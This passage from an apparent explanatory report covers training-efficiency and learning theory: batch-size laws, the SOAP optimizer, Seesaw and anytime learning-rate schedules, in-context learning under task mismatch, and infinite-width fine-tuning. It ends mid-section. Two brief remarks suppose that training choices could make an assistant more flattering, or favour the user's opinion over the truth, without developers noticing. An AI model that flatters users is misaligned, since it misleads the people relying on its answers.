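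Zhang and colleagues trained transformers with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters on C4. The effect of a badly tuned learning rate could easily be mistaken for an effect of batch size, so they searched over learning rates and momentum and tuned the other optimizer settings for each batch size. They also kept the learning rate constant after warm-up and evaluated a running average of the weights, so they could train each model until it reached the target loss without choosing the length of the run in advance. Sequence length and the choice between widening and deepening the model made little difference.

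When model size and data grew together, the critical batch size grew as the 0.47th power of model size, or by a factor of about 2.6 from 151 million to 1.2 billion parameters. When the researchers held the data at about 3 billion tokens, the same increase in model size raised the critical batch size by only about 20 per cent. Training a 302-million-parameter model on different amounts of data reproduced most of the growth, so data seems to be the main cause. If the 0.47 power law holds for data, a run on 100 times as much data can use batches about nine times as large, but still needs about 11 times as many steps.

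The weak effect of model size is to be expected, because sufficiently wide networks train almost identically in μP. To explain the effect of data, Zhang and colleagues analysed linear regression with noisy labels, using the same two power laws as the random-feature model, with exponent *b* for the eigenvalues and *a* for the task. (The paper uses these two letters the other way round.) As in that model, a run of *D*/*B* steps on *D* examples learns about *m* = (*D*/*B*)^(1/*b*) patterns and is left with a loss of about *m*^(−(*a*−1)). Label noise adds about *m*/*D*, because the run has to estimate *m* numbers from *D* noisy examples. The sum is smallest when *m* is about *D*^(1/*a*), which gives

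*B** ∝ *D*^(1 − *b*/*a*)

This holds when *a* is between *b* and 2*b* + 1. A smaller batch with a proportionally smaller learning rate would reach a similar loss but take more steps. If *a* is less than *b*, the missing patterns matter more than the noise, and the best batch size is one. To match the measured 0.47, *a* would have to be about 1.9 times *b*.

### SOAP: Adam in rotated coordinates

The critical batch size also depends on the optimizer. Adam, the standard choice, keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of the gradient's square. It divides the first by the square root of the second, which gives each weight its own step size. This helps less when the directions that need different step sizes are combinations of weights. An example is the loss ½(100*u*² + *v*²), where *u* = (*w*₁ + *w*₂)/√2 and *v* = (*w*₁ − *w*₂)/√2. This loss is curved 100 times more sharply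 along *u* than along *v*, but equally along *w*₁ and *w*₂. Adam therefore gives the two weights similar step sizes and can't take small steps along *u* and large ones along *v*, as it could if it worked in the coordinates *u* and *v*.

Shampoo, an older optimizer, finds suitable coordinates for each layer. If *G* is the gradient of a layer's weight matrix, Shampoo keeps running averages of *GG*ᵀ, which records how the gradient's rows vary with each other, and *G*ᵀ*G*, which does the same for its columns. It uses these two matrices as a preconditioner, which rescales the gradient before each step. For a layer of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, they have 2 million entries in total, while a matrix covering every pair of weights would have a trillion.

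Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *SOAP*, proved that an idealized version of Shampoo is equivalent to running Adafactor, a memory-saving relative of Adam, in the coordinates given by the eigenvectors of these tables. They then designed SOAP to run Adam itself in those coordinates. With the eigenvectors in the matrices *Q*ₗ and *Q*ᵣ, each step works as follows:

1. Rotate the gradient into the new coordinates: *G*′ = *Q*ₗᵀ*GQ*ᵣ.
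2. Update the running average of the squared entries of *G*′. Update the running average of past gradients as well, and rotate it in the same way.
3. Divide the averaged gradient by the square root of the averaged squares, entry by entry, as Adam does.
4. Rotate the result back and use it to change the weights.
5. Update *GG*ᵀ and *G*ᵀ*G*, and recompute the eigenvectors every few steps.

Recomputing the eigenvectors takes a lot of computation. Shampoo and SOAP perform about equally well when they recompute them at every step, but Shampoo deteriorates faster when the updates are less frequent. SOAP still adjusts its step sizes at every step, even when its eigenvectors are out of date.

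With batches of 2 million tokens, SOAP reached AdamW's final loss in at least 40 per cent fewer steps and 35 per cent less time on models with 360 million and 660 million parameters. With batches of 256,000 tokens, it saved at least 25 per cent of the steps and 15 per cent of the time on the smaller model. As batches grew, the number of steps SOAP needed fell more nearly in proportion than AdamW's did, so SOAP has a higher critical batch size. Vyas and colleagues estimated the savings from a curve fitted to shorter runs and measured speed on a single GPU. They note that leading language models were about 100 times larger than theirs and that nobody had yet confirmed the savings at that scale.

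Later evidence suggests smaller savings. In 2025, Kaiyue Wen and co-authors compared ten carefully tuned optimizers and found that the speed-up from the best matrix-based optimizers, a group that includes SOAP, fell from about 1.4 times at 100 million parameters to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. *Understanding SOAP from the Perspective of Gradient Whitening* (2025) supports the close theoretical link between SOAP and Shampoo and extends the comparison to image networks.

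### What the quadratic model assumes and predicts

Near any point in training, the loss is approximately

*L* ≈ *L*₀ + *g* · *δ* + ½ *δ*ᵀ*Hδ*

where *δ* is the distance the weights have moved from that point, *g* is the gradient there and *H*, called the Hessian, is a table of curvatures. The quadratic model treats *g* and *H* as fixed. Along an eigenvector of *H* with eigenvalue *λ*, the distance *x* to the bottom of the bowl then shrinks like an error pattern under a fixed kernel, except that noise enters at every step:

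*x*(*t*+1) = (1 − *ηλ*) *x*(*t*) + *η* × noise

The noise comes from the random choice of examples, and its variance is proportional to 1/*B*. A higher learning rate *η* shrinks *x* faster but adds more noise. For small steps, *x* eventually fluctuates around zero with a variance proportional to *η*/*B*, so halving the learning rate reduces the fluctuations as much as doubling the batch size does.

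The model also predicts when training becomes unstable. With large batches, the limit on *η* is 2/*λ*, where *λ* is the largest eigenvalue, as in ordinary gradient descent. With small batches, noise can make training diverge at a lower *η*, once *η*/*B* is too large.

Momentum, which adds a fraction of past steps to the current one, helps mainly with large batches. Without noise, the number of steps gradient descent needs is proportional to the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. Well-tuned momentum makes it proportional to the square root of that ratio, which is 100 when the ratio is 10,000. With small batches, progress is limited mainly by noise, which momentum does little to remove. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier experiments that show this pattern. In an abstract for ICML, Kakade announces lower bounds on how momentum and batch size interact, which he thinks point to limits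 on every method that uses only gradients.

Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, tested the approximation on a 150-million-parameter transformer trained on 3 billion tokens. They saved the model after every tenth of the run, trained each saved copy for another tenth on a quadratic approximation of the loss around that point, and measured the true loss of the result. From checkpoints in the first half of the run, the quadratic version predicted the fall in loss to within 10 per cent for at most 1.9 per cent of the training budget. From the 80 per cent mark, it did so for 5 to 6.5 per cent, depending on batch size. Making only the network linear and keeping the usual cross-entropy loss generally stayed accurate for longer.

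In a separate test, Meterez and colleagues varied the learning rate and batch size around their tuned values. Most training took place within a factor of two of the predicted stability limit. With batches of 1 and 64 sequences, stability depended on the ratio of learning rate to batch size, *η*/*B*, and with batches of 1,024 it depended on the learning rate alone, as the theory predicts.

In the transformer test, the quadratic model used gradients and curvatures from a partly trained network, and it worked for short stretches, mostly late in training. The test doesn't show that a developer could forecast a whole run from its starting point, so it supports a narrower claim than Kakade's statement to Lang that the model "tells you which run will win, and by how much".

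The measurements also conflict with a common assumption, needed to derive the critical batch size, that the Hessian's eigenvalues and the remaining error both fall faster than 1/*k*. For a version of the Hessian that leaves out the network's own curvature, the eigenvalues fell roughly as *k*^(−0.96), with similar slopes at every batch size. The remaining error fell only as *k*^(−0.1) to *k*^(−0.2). Some of the difference may arise because training had already removed the errors that are easiest to correct. Even so, the experiments of Zhang and colleagues support the batch-size law better than its derivation does.

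### Seesaw: larger batches instead of smaller steps

Developers usually lower the learning rate *η* during a run, often along a cosine curve, to reduce noise near the end. If the noise depends on *η*/*B*, they could increase the batch size *B* instead and finish in fewer steps. According to *Seesaw* (Meterez, Morwani and colleagues, 2025), developers of models such as Llama, Nemotron and OLMo already increase the batch size during training, but they do so by rules of thumb.

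Learning rate and batch size trade off differently under Adam because it divides the gradient by its typical size. When noise dominates the gradient, that size is proportional to 1/√*B*. Adam's effective learning rate is therefore proportional to *η*√*B*, and the fluctuations depend on *η*√*B*/*B*, or *η*/√*B*. Whenever the usual schedule would halve the learning rate, Seesaw divides it by √2 and doubles the batch. This halves *η*/√*B* and leaves the effective learning rate unchanged. Quadrupling the batch at a constant learning rate would also halve *η*/√*B*, but it would double the effective learning rate each time and eventually make training unstable.

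Meterez and colleagues compared Seesaw with cosine schedules on C4, using 20 tokens per parameter. The table shows the final loss for runs that started at about the critical batch size.

| Model | Starting batch, in sequences | Loss with cosine schedule | Loss with Seesaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million parameters | 256 | 3.0353 | 3.0346 |
| 300 million parameters | 512 | 2.8696 | 2.8700 |
| 600 million parameters | 1,024 | 2.7128 | 2.7132 |

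Seesaw took about 36 per cent fewer steps, close to the theoretical maximum of 1 − 2/π. A 100-day run would take about 64 days with the same total compute, if the developer had enough processors for the larger batches. When the 150-million-parameter model started at 1,024 sequences, well above its critical batch size, Seesaw did slightly worse than the cosine schedule, and the gap grew with larger batches. At those sizes noise no longer dominates the gradient, so the exchange rate no longer applies.

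### Anytime Pretraining: no fixed end date

A cosine schedule requires the developer to set the length of training in advance. If the developer stops early, the learning rate is still high and the model is worse than it could have been. In *Anytime Pretraining*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) looked for schedules that give a good model at any point in training.

Their method averages the weights over recent steps, which cancels much of the noise and allows the learning rate to stay high. For linear regression with *a* between *b* and 2*b*, they proved that averaging with a learning rate that falls as *t*^(−(1−*b*/*a*)) achieves the best possible rate of improvement, up to constant and logarithmic factors. The exponent has the same size as the one for the critical batch size, because lowering *η* and raising *B* have the same effect on noise.

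For language models, they tested a constant learning rate and one that eventually falls as 1/√*t*. They trained a 150-million-parameter model on up to 32 times the usual 20 tokens per parameter, and a 300-million-parameter model on up to 16 times that ratio. As baselines, they tuned a separate cosine run for each power-of-two multiple in between. They chose the settings that worked best at four times the usual data and kept them for the rest of the run. The smaller model stayed within 0.0051 of the best cosine loss, and the larger one beat its cosine baseline at every later comparison point. By comparison, doubling both the data and the model size, from 150 to 300 million parameters, lowered the loss by about 0.17 in the Seesaw tests.

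With batches of 4,096 sequences, a constant learning rate generally did better than the cosine schedule in the longer runs. The quadratic model predicts this, because large batches leave little noise for a falling learning rate to remove. But although the model led to a useful schedule, *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* found that quadratic approximations tracked constant-rate runs very poorly. All these runs used small models and no weight decay, so larger models may behave differently.

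### Does cheaper training help safety?

This work contributes to AI capabilities. Its experiments measure loss, training steps and time, not whether a model is honest or follows instructions safely. On the ICML website, Kakade describes his work as advancing the capabilities needed for artificial general intelligence. He told Lang that this kind of theory "can actually change how people train models".

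Researchers outside the group have used its work in at least one documented case. For the training runs in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), which covered 1 billion to 152 billion tokens, they set batch sizes at least 20 per cent below the critical size given by the law of Zhang and colleagues. Two of that law's authors worked at Amazon, which shows industry involvement but not adoption. Companies already increased batch sizes during training, so this practice is not evidence that they use Seesaw. Similar ideas also developed elsewhere. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) derives its own batch-size rule from a quadratic approximation, following work that OpenAI researchers published in 2018. Companies might therefore have found some of these savings without the Kempner group.

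Critics of capabilities research argue that cheaper training lets developers build more powerful models sooner, while safety methods don't improve as fast. These experiments show real savings in small models, but they can't establish whether the savings persist in the largest models or whether developers use them for further training, and the critics' argument depends on both. Seesaw fits the concern best because it shortens a training run without reducing its cost, which is most valuable to a developer racing competitors.

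The results are public, and the researchers released code for all five projects. Everyone can use the same methods, but the largest developers have the most compute to use them on. Seesaw in particular needs spare processors, and SOAP's savings are largest with large batches.

Academic groups benefit in some ways. *Enhancing neural network extrapolation in thermo-fluid systems using steady-state solutions* (2026) uses SOAP as its main optimizer for a physics problem. Anytime schedules also reduce the compute needed to study how models change with more data. Six separate cosine runs, at 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 times the usual amount of data, process 63 times that amount in total, while one anytime run processes 32 times that amount. This is good evidence of a benefit to research, though not necessarily to safety research.

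The claim that predictable training helps oversight has the least support. Developers could use a loss forecast to detect when a run is off its expected course, but none of these studies connects this to dangerous behaviour. Anytime schedules offer a more practical benefit. A developer who pauses a run for safety tests would have a nearly fully tuned model to test and could resume training later, even if the pause was unplanned. The loss measurements support this, though none of the studies tried it as a safety procedure. The same flexibility would also make it easier to train past a planned limit.

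### Inputs unlike the training data

The choice of optimizer can change a model's answers to unfamiliar inputs even when the training loss is the same. In the two-number example from the first section, with *c*₁ = 3 and *c*₂ = 1, gradient descent gives 0.8 on the input (1, −1). Adam removes the difference in size between the two gradients, so it moves both weights equally and gives (3 − 1)/(3 + 1), or 0.5. SOAP, if it treats the two weights as one small matrix, rotates its coordinates to match the gradient and gives 0.8 again. All three reach zero training loss. Batch size makes no difference here, because every example's gradient points along the same line. The quadratic model could reproduce this calculation if it tracked the weights, but Kakade's group uses it to predict loss, which is the same in all three cases. A developer who chose an optimizer by its loss and speed could therefore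 make an assistant more honest or more flattering without noticing.

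## In-context learning when test tasks differ from training tasks

Almost all the calculations so far give the loss on new inputs from the same source as the training data. For in-context learning, Pehlevan's group has also calculated the loss when the source changes. In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to its weights. For example, a language model given a few English sentences with their Italian translations may translate the next one correctly, even if its developers never trained it specifically to translate. Pretraining still matters, because it determines how the model uses the examples.

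### Regression problems in a prompt

In the solvable version, each prompt is a small regression problem. It contains *ℓ* worked examples, each an input *x*ᵢ with its answer *y*ᵢ, followed by a new input *x* without one. The answers follow a linear rule:

*y*ᵢ = *w* · *x*ᵢ + noise

The task vector *w* is a list of *d* numbers that stays the same within a prompt and differs between prompts. The model has to work out *w* from the examples and apply it to *x*.

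Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, solved this problem for a single layer of linear attention. Such a layer keeps the interactions between pairs of tokens that a transformer's attention relies on, but omits the normalization steps and the fully connected layers. After removing the weights that contribute little, and leaving out one minor term, the layer's prediction is

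*ŷ* = *x* · (*Γŵ*), where *ŵ* = (*d*/*ℓ*) Σᵢ *y*ᵢ*x*ᵢ

Any model could compute the vector *ŵ*, a crude estimate of the task, from the prompt. Pretraining sets only the *d*-by-*d* matrix *Γ*, which corrects this estimate. If the prompt is very long, *ŵ* is almost exactly *w*, and a *Γ* that left *ŵ* unchanged would solve every task. If the prompt is shorter, *ŵ* is noisy, and the model can reduce its average error by shrinking the estimate, especially in directions where the training tasks hardly varied.

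### From memorizing tasks to solving new ones

Lu and colleagues pretrained the layer on *n* prompts built from only *k* different task vectors, so many prompts shared a task. They let *ℓ*, *k*, *n* and *d* go to infinity together, with *ℓ*/*d*, *k*/*d* and *n*/*d*² fixed. Learning becomes possible at these scales because estimating a task with *d* unknowns takes about *d* examples, finding out how tasks vary takes about *d* tasks, and fitting the *d*² entries of *Γ* takes about *d*² prompts. For *d* = 100, that means roughly 100 examples per prompt, 100 tasks and 10,000 prompts.

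To separate memorizing from learning, they compared the model's error on new tasks with its error on new prompts that reuse the training tasks. With long prompts, many of them, and no noise, the gap between the two errors is

1 − *k*/*d* if *k* is less than *d*, and zero otherwise.

The right answers have a variance of one, so a model trained on 60 tasks in 100 dimensions has a gap equal to 40 per cent of that variance. This is because the 60 task vectors span only 60 of the 100 dimensions, and the trained *Γ* discards any part of *ŵ* outside them. This does no harm on the training tasks, but a new task loses 40 per cent of its variance on average. Noise in the answers widens the gap but doesn't move the transition.

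In prompts of ordinary length, the gap shrinks gradually, in proportion to *d*/*k*. It still shrinks much faster than it would for a pure memorizer, which compares the prompt with each stored task and answers with a weighted average of the stored tasks. A memorizer would need a number of tasks exponential in *d* to do well on new ones.

Allan Raventós and co-authors had observed a similar transition in transformers in 2023, and Lu and colleagues set out to explain it. When Lu and colleagues tested full transformers at *d* = 20, 40 and 80, the gap came close to zero at somewhat fewer than *d* tasks, so the larger architecture seems to need less variety. Parts of their derivation are heuristic, though simulations agree with them. Lu and colleagues also assume that the model trains on a fixed set of prompts until it fits them exactly. As a result, the error spikes when the number of prompts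 is about *d*². They don't expect this spike in language models trained mostly on fresh data.

### How the mismatch enters the error

In that theory, training and test tasks vary equally in every direction. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2025) allows each set of tasks to vary in any pattern, and the two patterns can differ. The "alignment" in the title means the match between the two sets of tasks, not AI alignment.

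The error on new tasks splits into two parts. One depends on the prompt length, the noise and the overall size of the test tasks, but not on their directions. The other measures the mismatch. Let *c*ᵢ be the variance of the training tasks along direction *i*, and *s*ᵢ the variance of the test tasks along the same direction. With many training tasks and more than *d*² prompts, the mismatch error is

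(1/*d*) Σᵢ *s*ᵢ *m*ᵢ, where *m*ᵢ = (*σ*/(*c*ᵢ + *σ*))² + *q*/(*c*ᵢ + *σ*)

*σ* is an effective noise level, equal to the sum of the label noise and the average training variance, divided by the number of examples per dimension. The trained *Γ* multiplies the estimate along direction *i* by *c*ᵢ/(*c*ᵢ + *σ*), which shrinks it by the fraction *σ*/(*c*ᵢ + *σ*). The first term in *m*ᵢ is the square of this fraction. The second term comes from random errors in *Γ* due to the limited number of pretraining prompts. The constant *q* goes to zero as the number of prompts grows.

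Suppose *σ* is 0.2, which corresponds to five noiseless examples per dimension and an average training variance of one. The model then keeps 90 per cent of the estimate along a direction with training variance 1.8, but only half along a direction with training variance 0.2. If we ignore *q*, a unit of test variance in the second direction adds 25 times as much error as a unit in the first.

When there are few training tasks, the formula also has to account for how well the true variances can be estimated from *k* tasks. Letey and colleagues do this with the same random-matrix methods the group used for ridge regression. The directions that matter most in training still have the smallest *m*ᵢ. They prove this for more than *d*² prompts, and their numerical checks suggest it also holds for fewer.

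Pretraining on more tasks can therefore increase the error on test tasks concentrated in directions that are weak in training. In a direction that training never uses, *m*ᵢ is 1 + *q*/*σ*. Additional tasks teach the model nothing about this direction, but they make the pretraining problem harder to fit, which increases *q*.

### A two-direction example

A simple case has two kinds of direction. Let *d* be 100, with 50 "strong" directions in which the training tasks have variance 1.8 and 50 "weak" ones in which they have variance 0.2. The prompts are long and free of noise, and the model has seen 50 tasks. A formula in the paper's appendix gives the fraction of a new task's variance that the model misses along a direction with variance *c* as 1/(1 + *xc*), where *x* makes the average missed fraction equal to 1 − *k*/*d*:

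½ [1/(1 + 1.8*x*) + 1/(1 + 0.2*x*)] = 0.5

The solution is *x* = 5/3, so the model misses a quarter of the variance in strong directions and three quarters in weak ones. If the test tasks vary in the same way as the training tasks, the error is ½(1.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.75), or 0.30. The table compares this error with those for other test tasks and for a specialized model whose training tasks had variance 2 in the strong directions and none in the weak ones.

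| Test variances (strong, weak) | Mixed training, 50 tasks | Specialized training, 50 tasks | Mixed training, 100 tasks or more | Specialized training, 100 tasks or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8, 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 1, 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.2, 1.8 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |

With mixed training on 50 tasks, reversing the test variances more than doubles the error, although the prompts contain as much information as before. Test tasks that use only the strong directions would give an error of 0.25, lower than on tasks that match the training set. Letey and colleagues prove more generally that, for a fixed training set and a fixed total variance, the easiest test tasks lie entirely along the strongest training direction.

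### When specialized pretraining helps

Even when a developer knows the test tasks, training on a different kind of task can work better, as the first row of the table shows. With only 50 training tasks, specialized training covers all the strong directions and leaves out the weak ones, which account for a tenth of the test variance. Mixed training spreads the same 50 tasks over all 100 directions and covers none of them fully.

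The advantage disappears as the number of tasks grows. In this example, mixed training catches up at about 77 tasks, and at 100 it makes no errors. Specialized training can't improve beyond 50 tasks because its tasks contain no information about the weak directions. It also does worse than mixed training if the developer has misjudged which directions the test tasks will use.

Letey and colleagues found the same pattern with variances that fall off as a power law. With few training tasks, a steeper power law in training than in testing reduced the error, but too steep a law increased it. The benefit faded once the model had seen enough tasks to learn the weaker directions.

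### Tests on nonlinear transformers

To see whether the mismatch measure works outside the linear model, Letey and colleagues trained a two-block transformer with ordinary softmax attention on the same kind of problem, with *d* = 20. They tested it on many sets of tasks and computed the rank correlation between its errors and different measures of mismatch. A correlation of 1 would mean that a measure ordered the test sets exactly by the transformer's error.

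| Measure of mismatch | Rank correlation with the transformer's error |
|---|---|
| The theory's mismatch error | 0.99 |
| A simpler version using only part of the formula | 0.98 |
| Test variances divided by training variances | 0.96 |
| Centred kernel alignment, a general measure of similarity | 0.39 |

This is good evidence that the mismatch between tasks drives the transformer's error. It is weaker evidence for the exact formula, because dividing the test variances by the training variances does almost as well. A rank correlation also doesn't measure whether the predicted errors are the right size. All the test sets varied along the same directions as the training set, only by different amounts, and the prompts contained artificial numbers instead of text.

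### Changed inputs, deeper models and longer reasoning

In all these calculations, the tasks change but the distribution of the inputs *x* does not. Bordelon and colleagues also change the input distribution in their theory of in-context regression. Their model has *L* attention layers, and each refines the previous estimate much like a step of gradient descent. If the inputs have the same variances in every pretraining prompt, the model encodes those variances in *Γ*. When prompts are long, one layer is then enough to solve new tasks, and adding more doesn't help.

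This solution is fragile. If the inputs had variance *λ* along some direction in training and have *λ*′ at test time, the part of the loss from that direction is multiplied by

(1 − *λ*′/*λ*)^(2*L*)

relative to a model that always answers zero. If the variance halves, a one-layer model is left with 25 per cent of that loss and a four-layer model with 0.4 per cent. If the variance triples, each layer overshoots, and the loss becomes 4 times as large with one layer and 256 times as large with four. Depth can therefore repair a moderate change in the inputs but makes a large one much worse. When the strong and weak input directions differ from prompt to prompt in pretraining, the model can't rely on one stored set of variances. It has to learn a more general procedure, and in this setting extra layers do help, even with very long prompts.

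Models that reason step by step can also repeat the refinement any number of times. A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a language model writes before its answer. *An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning* (Takanami and Pehlevan, 2026) represents these steps as successively refined estimates of *w* that the model adds to its own prompt. Whether more steps help depends on the number of pretraining tasks. For *d* = 100 and 200 noiseless examples per prompt, the paper's formula puts the boundary at 350 tasks. With fewer tasks, each further step eventually amplifies the error, which the paper calls overthinking.

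Takanami and Pehlevan draw their test tasks from the same distribution as the training tasks, so their result shows that long reasoning can hurt performance even without a distribution shift. The harm is probably greater when the distributions differ. They cite earlier theoretical work in which extra reasoning hurt performance because the training data underrepresented the input directions that the new task needed.

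### Error under a change of distribution, and dispositions

Few solvable models give the error for test data that differs from the training data, but this one is simple enough to do so. Pretraining fixes *Γ*, and the average squared error then depends on the test tasks only through their variances and covariances, so the same formula covers every possible set of test tasks. Abdulkadir Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan had done a similar calculation for kernel regression in 2021. The model allows only some differences between training and test. Tasks can use different directions and prompts can be longer or shorter, but the right answer is always a linear function of the input. Using the formula also requires knowing the new variances, and nobody can describe the future requests of a language model's users in this form.

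Even a perfect prediction of regression error would not tell us a model's disposition. An error of 0.70 on the reversed tasks means that the answers are far from correct, but a model that overestimated everything could have the same error as one that underestimated everything. The formula for *Γ* is more informative because it shows that the model underestimates how much a task depends on unfamiliar directions. This tendency is stable across many inputs, and the theory predicts it from the training data. But each prompt still has one right answer, and the tendency is only a way of missing it. Dispositions such as honesty and flattery differ in what the model aims for, and a model could pursue either aim very accurately.

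### Inputs unlike the training data

This theory directly gives the error on changed tasks, and it can also be applied to a prompt that fits two rules. In the two-number example from the first section, suppose every example in the prompt has *x*₁ = *x*₂, so "report *x*₁" and "report *x*₂" both fit. The crude estimate *ŵ* then gives the two numbers equal weight. If the pretraining tasks had variance 1.8 along the first number and 0.2 along the second, and *σ* is 0.2, *Γ* multiplies the two weights by 0.9 and 0.5. The model's answer to (1, −1) is therefore 0.4/1.4, or about 29 per cent, of its answer to (1, 1), which is closer to the first rule than to the second. The prompt favours neither rule, so this preference comes entirely from the pretraining tasks. Letey and colleagues did not study such prompts, and their formula for *Γ* assumes many dimensions instead of two. Applying the same reasoning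 to an assistant would require measuring how far its pretraining tasks depended on the truth and how far on the user's opinion, and none of these studies includes such a measurement.

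## A solvable theory of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning, unlike prompting, changes a model's weights. The result depends on both pretraining and the new examples, so a theory has to track how the network's features change during pretraining and fine-tuning. *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks* (Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2025) gives such a theory for very wide networks with one hidden layer.

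### Source task, target task and a shared kernel

The network first learns a source task from *P*₁ examples and then a target task from *P*₂ examples, usually fewer. With *D* input numbers and *N* hidden neurons, its output is

*f*(*x*) = (1/(*γN*)) Σᵢ *a*ᵢ *φ*(*w*ᵢ · *x*/√*D*)

A large *γ* means rich training. The theory lets this constant differ between phases, with *γ*₁ for pretraining and *γ*₂ for fine-tuning. Between the phases, the output weights *a*ᵢ return to random values while the input weights *w*ᵢ keep their pretrained values. The network therefore starts the target task with the features it learned in pretraining, but has to learn again how to turn them into answers.

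In the limit of infinite width, each neuron's input on a target example *x* follows an equation with two parts. If we leave out weight decay, it is

*h*(*x*, *t*) = *h̄*(*x*) + *γ*₂ ∫ Σ_ν Δ_ν(*s*) *g*_ν(*s*) (*x* · *x*_ν/*D*) d*s*

The first part, *h̄*, is the neuron's input after pretraining. The second sums the corrections from every target example *x*_ν, each proportional to the remaining error Δ_ν, the neuron's gradient *g*_ν and the similarity between *x* and *x*_ν. The kernel is the average of *φ*(*h*(*x*))*φ*(*h*(*x*′)) over neurons. It depends on the source labels through *h̄* and on the target labels through the errors. As *γ*₂ approaches zero, the corrections vanish and the kernel stays at its pretrained value.

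The version that Lauditi and colleagues presented at ICLR in 2026 covers fine-tuning on top of fixed pretrained features as well as the case where both phases are rich. There, the two tasks are linked mainly by the starting weights. The first version relied more on an elastic penalty, (*δ*/2)(*w* − *w̄*)², which pulls each input weight towards its pretrained value *w̄*, and the later one keeps this in a separate Bayesian analysis. Together with ordinary weight decay, *w*²/2, the penalty equals

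½(1 + *δ*) (*w* − *δw̄*/(1 + *δ*))²

plus a constant. Before the target data have any influence, the new weights therefore scatter around a fraction *δ*/(1 + *δ*) of their pretrained values, with variance 1/(1 + *δ*). For linear neurons and lazy fine-tuning, the kernel is then a mixture:

*K* = *K*_random/(1 + *δ*) + (*δ*/(1 + *δ*))² *K*_source

At *δ* = 9, the kernel of a random network has a weight of 0.1 and the pretrained kernel has a weight of 0.81. When fine-tuning is rich, the kernel also grows towards the target labels, and the best penalty depends on whether pretraining or fine-tuning was richer. Lauditi and colleagues show this with a linear network that learns the same eight examples twice. A stronger penalty improved the kernel's match to the labels if pretraining was richer and worsened it if fine-tuning was.

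### When pretraining helps a linear network

The clearest predictions come from a linear network whose source and target answers are both weighted sums of *D* random inputs. Let *ρ* be the similarity of the two tasks, measured as the cosine of the angle between their lists of weights. With unlimited source data, pretraining leaves the kernel

*K*(*x*, *x*′) = *x* · *x*′ + *χ* (*s* · *x*)(*s* · *x*′), where *χ* = √(1 + *γ*₁²) − 1

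and *s* is a vector of length one that points in the source task's direction. Rich pretraining has amplified one feature, the one that the source task needed, and left all the others alone. If fine-tuning is lazy and uses *νD* examples without noise, with *ν* below one, the final loss on the target task is

*L* = (1 − *ν*) [1 − *ρ*² + *ρ*²/(1 + *χν*)²]

on a scale where a network that always answers zero has a loss of one. (This is the paper's formula, rearranged.) The factor 1 − *ν* is the loss without pretraining. Pretraining reduces only the share *ρ*² of the target that lies along the source direction. For 100 inputs and *γ*₁ = 5, the formula gives these losses:

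| Similarity, *ρ* | 10 target examples | 50 target examples | 90 target examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (or no pretraining) | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| 0.8 | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.005 |

At a similarity of 0.8, pretraining lowers the loss by about 0.29 with either 10 or 50 target examples, but by only 0.06 with 90, when little error remains. Lazy pretraining doesn't help, because *χ* is then zero. Pretraining never hurts in this setting, even when the tasks have nothing in common.

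The similarity enters only as *ρ*², so a source task helps just as much if its answers have the opposite sign. Pretraining has made the relevant feature easy to use, and the new output weights can use it with either sign.

Scarce source data can limit fine-tuning, because the network also amplifies accidental patterns in the source examples. In the extreme case where the initial weights are tiny and pretraining is as rich as possible, the network keeps a single feature that mixes the source direction with noise. If the target is unrelated to that noise, the loss after fine-tuning is 1 − *ν*₁*ρ*², where *ν*₁ is the number of source examples per input and *ρ* is the similarity between source and target. More target data can't lower this loss, since the network has only one coefficient left to learn. With 50 source examples, 100 inputs and a similarity of 0.8, the loss stays at 0.68. A network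 without pretraining reaches 0.68 with 32 target examples and does better with more.

Between these extremes, Lauditi and colleagues assume a form for the kernel with three coefficients, one each for the source direction, the noise and the overlap between them. They do not solve for these coefficients from the training dynamics, so the theory is less complete here.

### Polynomials and images

Nonlinear networks mostly behaved as the linear case suggests. In one test, a network learned a linear function of 75 inputs from 1,000 examples, then the square of that function from 20. Keeping the pretrained features lowered its loss. In another test, a network was pretrained on a quadratic polynomial and fine-tuned on a cubic one along a similar direction (*ρ* = 0.8). Richer pretraining always helped more when there was plenty of pretraining data, but very rich pretraining did worse than none when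 there was little.

The order of the tasks also mattered. A network that had first learned a fifth-degree polynomial learned a quadratic one more slowly than a network starting from random weights did, and sometimes settled at a higher loss. The penalty kept the pretrained network from discarding complicated features that the simpler task didn't need. With a large enough *γ*₂, the pretrained network eventually caught up.

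The image experiments used two-layer networks with 20,000 hidden neurons. In the first version of the paper, the source task was to separate two classes of CIFAR-10 images (cars and birds in the dataset's usual numbering) using 1,000 examples, and the target task was to separate ships from trucks using 50. Test loss fell steadily as the penalty *δ* increased, at every strength of feature learning *γ*₂ tested, and was lowest when both were high. At *γ*₂ = 0.5, the gain was large for small target sets. In a second pair of tasks, the source data were 400 handwritten zeros and ones, and the target data were 50 images of two kinds of clothing. The kernel separated the clothing most clearly when *δ* and *γ*₂ were both well chosen. In simulations of the Bayesian version, nearly lazy fine-tuning benefited least from pretraining and an intermediate *γ*₂ worked best, so maximizing both settings isn't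 always the best choice.

The predicted curves match the simulated networks closely, which is good evidence that the infinite-width equations are right. The match is less impressive as a forecast because, for images, the equations require every training example as input and must be solved numerically, and no single number like *ρ* measures how similar two image tasks are. The paper shows the image losses only as plotted curves, for tasks with two classes each.

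### Fine-tuning as lazy training around the pretrained weights

An older approach skips the theory of pretraining and takes the pretrained model as given. If fine-tuning moves the weights only a little from their pretrained values *θ*₀, then

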